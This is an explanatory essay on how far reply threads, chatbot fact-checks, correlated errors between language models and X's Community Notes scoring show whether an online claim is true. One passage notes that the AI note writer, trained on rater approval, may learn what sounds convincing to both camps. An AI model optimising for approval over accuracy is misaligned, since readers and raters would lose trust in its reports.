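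In the self-selection model, doubters who are keen to reply don't weaken the signal as long as they are equally keen under true and false claims. But the survey suggests that the keenest doubters may be less accurate than the others. Suppose a sixth of readers hold strong anti-expert views and doubt half of all claims, true or false, while everyone else doubts 10% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If all doubters were equally likely to reply, a false claim would draw 3 times as many denials as a true one. If the anti-expert doubters reply 2.7 times as often as the others, as the figures of 42% and 16% suggest, the ratio falls to about 2.1, which is a weaker signal but still a signal.

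Nobody knows how close this is to the real figures. Stöckel and colleagues could not check whether people's corrections were right. The answers are self-reports from one country, and "false information" meant whatever the respondent thought was false. People who wrongly reject a lot of true news would also have more occasions to write corrections, so the survey may understate how many denials come from them. The answers also don't show how often people reply to support a post they believe, so we can't use them to work out how much keener doubters are to reply than believers.

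### Regulars, occasional commenters and party

Objections seem rarer on Facebook than the German survey answers suggest. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, reports that 7.1% of 294,988 Facebook commenters posted at least one objection. The comparison is loose because the German survey asked people about their habits, while the French figure counts what they did within one collection of comments. Of the roughly 21,000 people who objected, 83.7% did so only once, so the objections came from many people rather than a small group of regulars.

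Commenting in general is less evenly spread across users. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, finds that most users post only one or two comments while a few post a great many. It leaves out people who never comment, who by a common rule of thumb are about 90% of an online audience, so inequality across the whole audience is larger.

A reader should therefore count people instead of replies where possible. *From Niche to Mainstream* (2025) similarly measures how many different users wrote the first comments in a thread. Suppose five people write ten replies each in a thread, never changing their minds, and another 50 people write one each. The thread has 100 replies from 55 people, but even if those people judged independently, the share of replies supporting the claim is only as precise as a share based on about 18 independent replies.

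In the German survey, party affiliation hardly predicted how often people correct others, except that those who felt close to no party did so less. This result doesn't show whether people mainly challenge posts from the other side. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) offers some evidence from 1.67 million English-language requests on X for a fact-check by Grok or Perplexity, both AI assistants. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, which suggests that people don't question only their opponents.

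Both assistants also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, so users may have questioned these posts more partly because they were less accurate. Visibility may also play a part, if Republicans' posts are more widely read on X. Requests for fact-checks may also differ from open disputes, because people may question posts from both sides but openly dispute only the other side's.

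### Which replies the platforms put first

X's *Conversations Recommendations* describes how the system that ranks replies first gathers candidates from a store of up to 3,200 of the most recent replies. In longer threads, it adds the top 800 from a search index. X says that a post can have more than 100,000 replies, so in such a thread the system would gather about 4% of them. An eyewitness's reply from the first minutes could be left out unless the search model ranked it highly.

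A program then predicts how likely the reader is to like, repost, answer, mute or report each reply. X combines these predictions using weights tuned to increase the time people spend on the platform. It first shows replies from accounts the reader follows and replies the original author has answered, then replies from verified accounts, then all others. It moves abusive replies to a separate section. Readers can sort by "Latest" or "Likes" instead.

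Facebook's rules are similar, but Meta doesn't list payment as a factor. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, comments by the reader, their friends and the post's author may come first. The system ranks the others by relevance and popularity, using predictions such as how likely the reader is to like a comment and whether it will start a discussion. It demotes comments that look like spam or abuse, or that people are likely to hide or report. Readers can switch to "Newest", or to "All comments", which includes some that the filters removed. On Instagram, Meta also places pinned comments near the top.

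Neither company lists a check on whether a reply is accurate. Meta tries to predict whether a comment is relevant, insightful and respectful. This may favour a careful correction over a reply that just says "fake!", but an insightful comment can still be wrong.

The factor by which ranking favours denials varies between readers and between threads. If it were the same under every post, ranking would preserve the crowd signal, as self-selection would under the same condition. Even a random sample of ten from 100 replies would typically miss the true share of support by about 15 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

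The person who posts a claim can also influence which replies people see. X lets users hide replies to their posts, though anyone can still open them by clicking "View hidden replies". If 40 of 100 replies deny a claim and the poster hides 30 of them, denials fall from 40% to 14% of the replies most people see. Answering friendly replies could also make denials less prominent, though to a lesser degree, because X moves replies the poster has answered towards the top. People who knowingly post false claims have the most reason to do both. The hidden replies could therefore be more informative than the visible ones, but nobody seems to have measured this.

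Researchers, like readers, can miss posts that have been deleted. When Wack and Warren looked in August 2026 for the posts that people had asked Grok about in January and February, 11.5% were no longer public. Their finding that Grok judged about half of the questioned posts true covers only the posts that were still public. If every missing post had been false, the share would be about 45%. The same can happen with replies if people delete the ones that turned out to be wrong.

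### Automated accounts and AI-written replies

Replies may also come from fewer minds than there are accounts. An extreme case is a social network on which only AI agents post. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) analysed 2.8 million comments and about 360,000 posts there by 47,379 agents over 23 days. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of this activity, and the researchers classified 62% of the comments as having little substance. An earlier analysis found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments. A comment count on such a network is very weak evidence of how many participants hold a view. But people built this network for agents, so we can't use it to estimate how many automated accounts reply to ordinary posts.

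AI-written replies seem to be uncommon, at least on Reddit. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analysed posts and replies on five platforms in 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 98.1% of the Reddit replies were human-written, while 11.6% of top-level posts were AI-written. Pangram found much more AI text in long posts on other platforms. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports a figure of 41% for LinkedIn posts of over 250 words.

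The Reddit figure leaves out most replies that simply support or deny a claim, which are the ones that matter most here. 404 Media explains that the data came from about a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past and agreed to share, and that the shortest category started at 50 words. Most replies of this kind are much shorter. The users had also chosen to install an AI detector, so they may not read the same threads as everyone else.

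*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared comments in communities where people ask for information with comments in other communities. After ChatGPT's release, machine-like text did not increase faster in the first group. By one detector, it fell by 5.7% relative to the second group, but another detector didn't confirm this. The comparison would miss any increase that affected both groups equally. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated, but that estimate covers posts rather than comments, and the period began before ChatGPT was released.

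A low average can hide a few badly affected threads. If 2% of all replies are AI-written, that could mean two in every hundred-reply thread, which would hardly matter, or one thread in fifty written entirely by AI. X apparently looks for such replies. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's outside reading of the company's published code, X automatically applies 30-day labels for "fast reply spam" and "llm slop". The labels don't show how common either is.

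### Asking Grok under a post

Many AI-written replies appear because a user asked for them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and in 17.8% of all requests the user asked whether something was true. Most users (76.8%) called on Grok only once in the sample. Its answers usually reached small audiences and rarely went beyond the person who had asked.

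Requests for a fact-check can be informative even if nobody reads the answers. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, called a large number of "@grok is this true" replies a good sign that a post could contain "viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim". But a reader who wants to know which of the two it is can't tell from the number of replies.

Grok judged 51.4% of the questioned posts true when Wack and Warren counted each post once, but 46.9% when they counted a post once for every question about it. These figures imply that the sample had about 1.35 questions per post judged false and 1.13 per post judged true. The sample contained only a tenth of matching requests, so the real numbers per post were higher. Many questions about a post may therefore be a reason to doubt it, even if a single question is not, though a few very popular false posts could have produced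 the whole difference. A language model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or containing no real question.

An answer from Grok could be decisive evidence if it pointed to something readers can check, but only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

Grok's accuracy in breaking news is also doubtful. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), based on about 130,000 posts, describes inaccurate and conflicting answers during that war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the war that began in Iran in February 2026, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly by citing fact-checkers. Those correct answers were useful to readers but added no evidence to what the fact-checkers had already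 provided.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both judged and opposite ratings to 13.6%. The paper also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which chatbot fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew the answer came from Grok. Because chatbot answers can change beliefs, a visible one could make later replies more alike, but this probably matters in relatively few threads if most answers reach only the person who asked.

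Replies can also influence fact-checks. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a program that writes fact-checking notes for posts on X. The program instructs its language model to read the thread's top comments first, to see how others interpret the post and where to look for evidence. This is a sensible way to find the one well-informed reply, but a reader who then counts both the comments and the program's verdict counts some of the same evidence twice.

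### How often language models make the same mistake

Agreement among AI accounts about a claim is stronger evidence when the models behind them tend to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions that hundreds of models had already answered. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

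Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by asking a second model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of independent judges to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the effective number above 2.6.

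The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. If their errors had been independent, the odds would have been about 5,000 to 1.

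By the same measure, ten human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors the humans, because the answer treated as correct was the one most of 100 human judges had chosen. If most people shared a mistake, judges who made it would have been marked right, and a model that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

The pattern also appears in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies also tended to share confident mistakes on hard science questions, but with only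 46 questions the result was not statistically significant.

None of these tests used live rumours. The 52.6% agreement between Grok and Perplexity doesn't show that chatbots are more independent in real threads, because two chatbots can disagree often and still make the same mistakes on the most convincing fakes. When a story is new, they may also find the same few reports online.

Many accounts running one model are a more extreme case than nine different models, because they share the same training and usually much of the same evidence when they judge the same post. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.9, a thousand of them provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent replies. Even if random variation between answers lowered the correlation to 0.5, they would provide no more evidence than two. Accounts whose operator chose their side in advance provide none, because they would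 post the same replies whether the claim was true or false.

Accounts that repeat one verdict can make a thread less informative to a reader who counts every reply equally. Suppose 40 people judge a claim independently, and 60 accounts then repeat the verdict of a single model that is about as accurate as one of those people. The share of support among all 100 replies is only as precise as the average of about three independent replies, down from 40 before the accounts replied. If 30 of the 40 people denied the claim and the model supported it, the thread would show 70% support.

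## Deployed systems: weighting a crowd's ratings

A reader who counts replies has to count them equally, because a thread shows little about which people share a bias. A platform with years of ratings from the same people can estimate who does and give some ratings more weight. The best-documented attempt is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record of following X's rules. X shows a note to everyone who sees the post only if the note's ratings pass a test.

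### How X scores a note

Until the end of February 2022, X used a form of majority rule. To be displayed, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents, so one camp could get a note displayed without the other's support. X then switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

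Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the current version. It scores "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is a global average, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it raises the prediction when their signs match and lowers it when their signs differ. X's software estimates all these numbers together, without anyone entering political information, by finding the values that best fit the ratings that 1.5 million people gave to about 3 million notes. A note passes if i_n is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

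Suppose everyone's baseline (μ + i_u) is 0.2, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from raters at +1 | 90 of 90 | 14 of 20 |
| "Helpful" from raters at −1 | 1 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| "Helpful" overall | 91% | 70% |
| Viewpoint factor of the note | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two camps' average ratings of Note A are 1.0 and 0.1. The model fits them exactly if 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1.0 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1, which gives a note term, i_n, of 0.35. Note A would have passed the old test and Note B would have failed it. The new test reverses both results, even though Note A has more than three times as many "helpful" votes as Note B.

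The real scores are lower because the software also penalises large values. The penalty on the note term works roughly like adding nine ratings that show no helpfulness beyond the raters' baseline. In the example, it lowers Note A to about 0.30 and Note B to about 0.41, which is still above the threshold. The penalty matters most for notes with few ratings. If both camps are equally represented, ten unanimous "helpful" ratings would give a score of 0.42, but nine out of ten would give only 0.37. Even a "somewhat helpful" rating can push a borderline note below the threshold.

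X's documentation from March 2025 describes a delay of at least 30 minutes before a note appears, to gather more ratings, and up to 180 minutes more if a model predicts that the note will lose its status. X locks a note's status two weeks after the note was written. Since November 2025, an additional model called the Gaussian scorer has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings, so the 0.40 threshold no longer decides every case.

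Bridging can recover information that a raw count loses, because it removes bias that pulls the two camps in opposite directions. If partisanship raises one camp's approval and lowers the other's by the same amount, giving the camps equal weight cancels this bias. A raw count of 90 people from one camp and 10 from the other keeps 80% of it. But bridging can't remove a mistake that both camps make. If a note cites a convincing fake and everyone believes it, the software treats their agreement as a sign of quality.

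### Whether the displayed notes are better

Defenders of the system often cite a 2024 study in which medical professionals checked notes about Covid-19 vaccines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that 97% of the notes were entirely accurate, while Laprevotte gives 98%. Both rates are high, but the study covers one subject on which medical evidence is plentiful. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of notes from 2025 or 2026.

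The figure also doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. If 97% of the undisplayed notes were accurate too, passing X's test would be no evidence of accuracy. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of displayed and undisplayed notes on similar posts.

Bertani and colleagues tested whether bridging selected better notes than majority rule. Ten independent evaluators judged the helpfulness of 160 notes, half from before the switch to bridging and half from after it. The later notes had a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The test result implies that a random later note would score higher than a random earlier one about 56% of the time. Contributors and topics could also have changed in the meantime, so the comparison is weak evidence that bridging improved the selection.

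Laprevotte's test is larger and measures what ordinary raters think better. People normally rate a note because the post appeared in their feed, so they may already have strong views about it. X also shows some notes to raters at random and marks the resulting ratings in its public data. The people who give these ratings are closer to a solicited crowd, whose members a researcher or platform has chosen.

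He proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already displayed. His rule counts support, opposition and the number of raters in each camp, including raters at the extremes. A note passes if it does at least as well as five displayed notes on every measure, no rejected note does as well, and it would still pass after one more strongly negative rating. He replayed X's ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had displayed 91,670 of them, and his rule would have added 35,945.

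Among the randomly chosen raters who called a note either helpful or not helpful, 85.8% called the added notes helpful. The figure was 86.5% for notes that only X's rule approved and 92.0% for notes that both rules approved. Ratings that X already has can therefore identify many more notes that people find helpful, although the added notes scored slightly lower than X's displayed notes as a whole (90.8%). When Laprevotte waited until each note's status locked, his rule added 22,351 notes, which scored 91.0%.

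His rule did better than versions of X's core model with a lower threshold, but a loosened version of the Gaussian scorer added notes that did slightly better than his, so the gain doesn't prove that his rule is the best one. All these scores also measure helpfulness rather than accuracy.

### Few notes, and late ones

Only about 9% of notes ever appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts on X at about 6 hours. If reposting falls off at a steady rate, 95% of reposts would have happened by the time an average note appears. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of just over 15 hours, by which time about 82% would have happened. Commenters often dispute a post in the replies within minutes.

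*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measures delays in a collection of about 30,000 notes on health. The first note typically came 10.4 hours after the post, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. They never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

X's team and its critics explain these figures differently. Miller and colleagues stress the shortage of ratings. About 54% of notes without a verdict have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. Laprevotte also found that a third of notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had.

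Critics blame the demand for agreement. ISD reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often stayed unpublished, while about half the notes in its sample concerned lighter subjects. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and data on ideology in 13 countries. In the earlier example, Note A could be accurate and still fail because it corrects something that one camp wants to believe.

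Both explanations seem partly right. In a field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, X displayed 20.9% of human-written notes with at least 10 ratings, 27.0% of those with at least 30 and 28.8% of those with at least 50. More ratings therefore help, but most notes with at least 50 still don't appear. Some of those are probably bad or unnecessary, and the percentages don't show how many are good notes that split the raters.

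A defender could accept this drawback, because a correction that one camp rejects may not persuade that camp anyway. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026), a researcher who has supported the idea since 2022, values the legitimacy that a crowd can give a correction, but also writes that consensus has limits. Displaying few notes may be a reasonable choice for a platform that wants to avoid wrong corrections, but it means that a missing note gives readers almost no evidence about whether a claim is true.

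The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections. Even if true claims never received notes, the absence of a note would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.931, or 1.07, which would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 52%.

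### Partisan and coordinated rating

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the earlier Birdwatch system in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to Laprevotte's summary, contributors disproportionately flagged and rated content they disagreed with. Bridging reduces the effect of this on which notes appear, but contributors still choose which posts to write about. Users request notes more often on posts by Democrats, while contributors write them more often on posts by Republicans. That imbalance could come from bias, but the AI assistants' lower ratings of posts from Republican-leaning accounts suggest that a real difference in accuracy may also contribute.

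The rule change may also have altered how people rate. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors divided less neatly into two opposing groups after the switch (a score of 0.649, down from 0.740), although the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. People who want to write notes must first show that their ratings match the eventual verdicts. This rewards looking for notes that both camps will accept, but also guessing how others will rate, which could make ratings less independent.

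Some raters coordinate openly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that disputed a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained helpful status after about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. Journalism researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that ordinary ratings can also cause notes to lose their status. But in Laprevotte's simulation, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. His own rule cut this to 5.6%, but it let five accounts promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%.

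### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside programs submit notes, which human contributors then rate. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI notes in the first seven months, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of them, more than double the rate for human notes. By June 2026 one program, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the displayed ones, according to Miller and colleagues.

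Indicator warned that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". DiResta says the six dominant AI writers belong to X, and X's team confirms it runs the Community Writer through several accounts. The team replies that people still decide which notes appear, and that AI writers add coverage. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones.

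Human raters do stop some errors. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note about an event in September 2025 that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters kept the note from appearing.

A high approval rate doesn't show that AI notes are more accurate than human ones. X trained one of the Community Writer's two language models on what raters had found helpful. Another model discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, and a further one can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it is doing badly. A system refined this way may learn to be accurate, but it may also learn what sounds convincing to both camps. Approval rates also depend on which posts the programs choose. In the field test, AI and human notes with at least 30 ratings did about equally well (27.9% and 27.0%).

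People can also edit AI notes, but X displays few of these collaborative notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, so the low figure may reflect a lack of attention more than poor quality.

The Community Writer uses versions of Grok to write and check its notes. If a reader asks Grok about a post and one of these notes agrees with the answer, both may contain the same mistake. The human ratings are more independent evidence, provided that raters check the sources.

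### Meta's version

Meta began testing Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025 to replace its US third-party fact-checking programme. It adopted X's published algorithm, but Laprevotte describes Meta's current system as closed-source, so outsiders can't replay its decisions. Citing a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, he also reports that Meta published only 6% of proposed notes. The Board wrote that the delays and the small number of notes raise serious doubts about whether the system can address harmful misinformation.

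Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes the same design as a way to draw on a broader range of voices without making Meta an arbiter of truth. The November 2026 midterms were the system's first nationwide American election. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes appeared on politicians' posts but that some were not fact-checks, so a displayed note does not always mean that the post was judged false.

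A reader can't apply the bridging formula to an ordinary thread on either company's platforms. The formula requires the same people to answer the same question about many different notes, and X counts only raters who have rated at least ten. Repliers write whatever they like, and many appear only once or twice in a collection of comments. A reader can look for a rough equivalent, such as a known Democrat who disputes a claim favorable to Democrats. One such reply may be better evidence than many from Republicans, but the reader has to know the person's politics.

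### Asking people to predict the other answers

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another rule, which needs no history of ratings. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Under this rule, the best answer is the "surprisingly popular" one, which gets more votes than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say "yes" because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 people out of 100 say "yes" and on average expect 75% of the others to agree. The 35 who say "no" know about Harrisburg, but they know that most people don't, so they expect 85% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is then 78.5%, well above the actual 65%. "No" gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 21.5%, so the correct answer is the surprisingly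 popular one.

The rule works because it compares actual support with the support people predicted. Suppose a claim gets 90% support if it is true and 70% if it is false, and people know both figures but are unsure whether the claim is true. Each person should predict a figure between the two, so the average prediction will also fall between them. Actual support will be above that average if the claim is true and below it if the claim is false. A researcher who has the predictions therefore doesn't need to know the two figures, whereas a reader who sees only 70 supporting replies out of 100 would have to learn them from past threads.

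Prelec and colleagues report that the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting over several hundred questions. The rule depends on some people having information that others lack. If everyone relies on the same misleading photo and nobody knows its date, the votes and predictions won't reveal the mistake. People also need a rough idea of how others will answer, which seems easier for questions about state capitals than for a rumour that is ten minutes old.

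Most repliers don't make these predictions. Some may write that "everyone is falling for this", but they have already seen earlier replies. The number of likes is no substitute, because likes show what people approve of, not what they expected. A platform could collect the predictions by asking a random sample of readers both questions before they open the replies.

### Rewarding people for backing the right side early

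A person's record could also determine how much weight their opinion gets. When researchers know the answers to earlier questions, they can weight people by their past accuracy. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method that doesn't require known answers.

Researchers used a language model to simulate 100 people, or agents, choosing between two scientific theories, one arbitrarily designated as true. At the start, 70 agents believed the false theory and 30 the true one, including 10 who were very unlikely to change their minds. In each of 30 rounds, the agents saw noisy reports of each theory's progress and chose which one to support. Their choices determined each theory's funding, which affected its progress.

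An agent gained credibility if the theory it had backed later gained credible support, and lost credibility if that support fell. The change was larger for agents that had backed the theory before it was popular. Credible agents had more influence on later funding. The system also penalized sudden surges of support from agents with little credibility.

In the average of ten runs, this system moved the group steadily towards the true theory. Giving every agent an equal, visible vote moved the group away from the truth, as did weighting agents by how much they had staked on a theory. When agents saw only the progress reports and not one another's choices, the group improved slowly. These results fit the earlier experiments on copying, in which a wrong early majority could persist when everyone could see it.

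The starting conditions helped the credibility system because its ten most stubborn agents all believed the true theory, and no equally stubborn group believed the false one. The basic test therefore can't show whether the system rewards people for being right or for holding a minority view until others join them. He and colleagues also found that every method fell towards chance when the progress reports were too noisy. They didn't test attackers who earn credibility honestly and then use it to spread a falsehood, or groups that pay others to shift their support. They also haven't tested the system on records of real people's judgments.

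Even if the method worked with real people, it would need the same participants to return for many rounds as new evidence arrived. In a thread about a second gunman, many people reply once and leave before anyone knows whether there was one. A platform could link their replies to those they made in earlier threads, but it would have to find out which of the earlier claims were true, or trust that later opinion had moved towards the truth.
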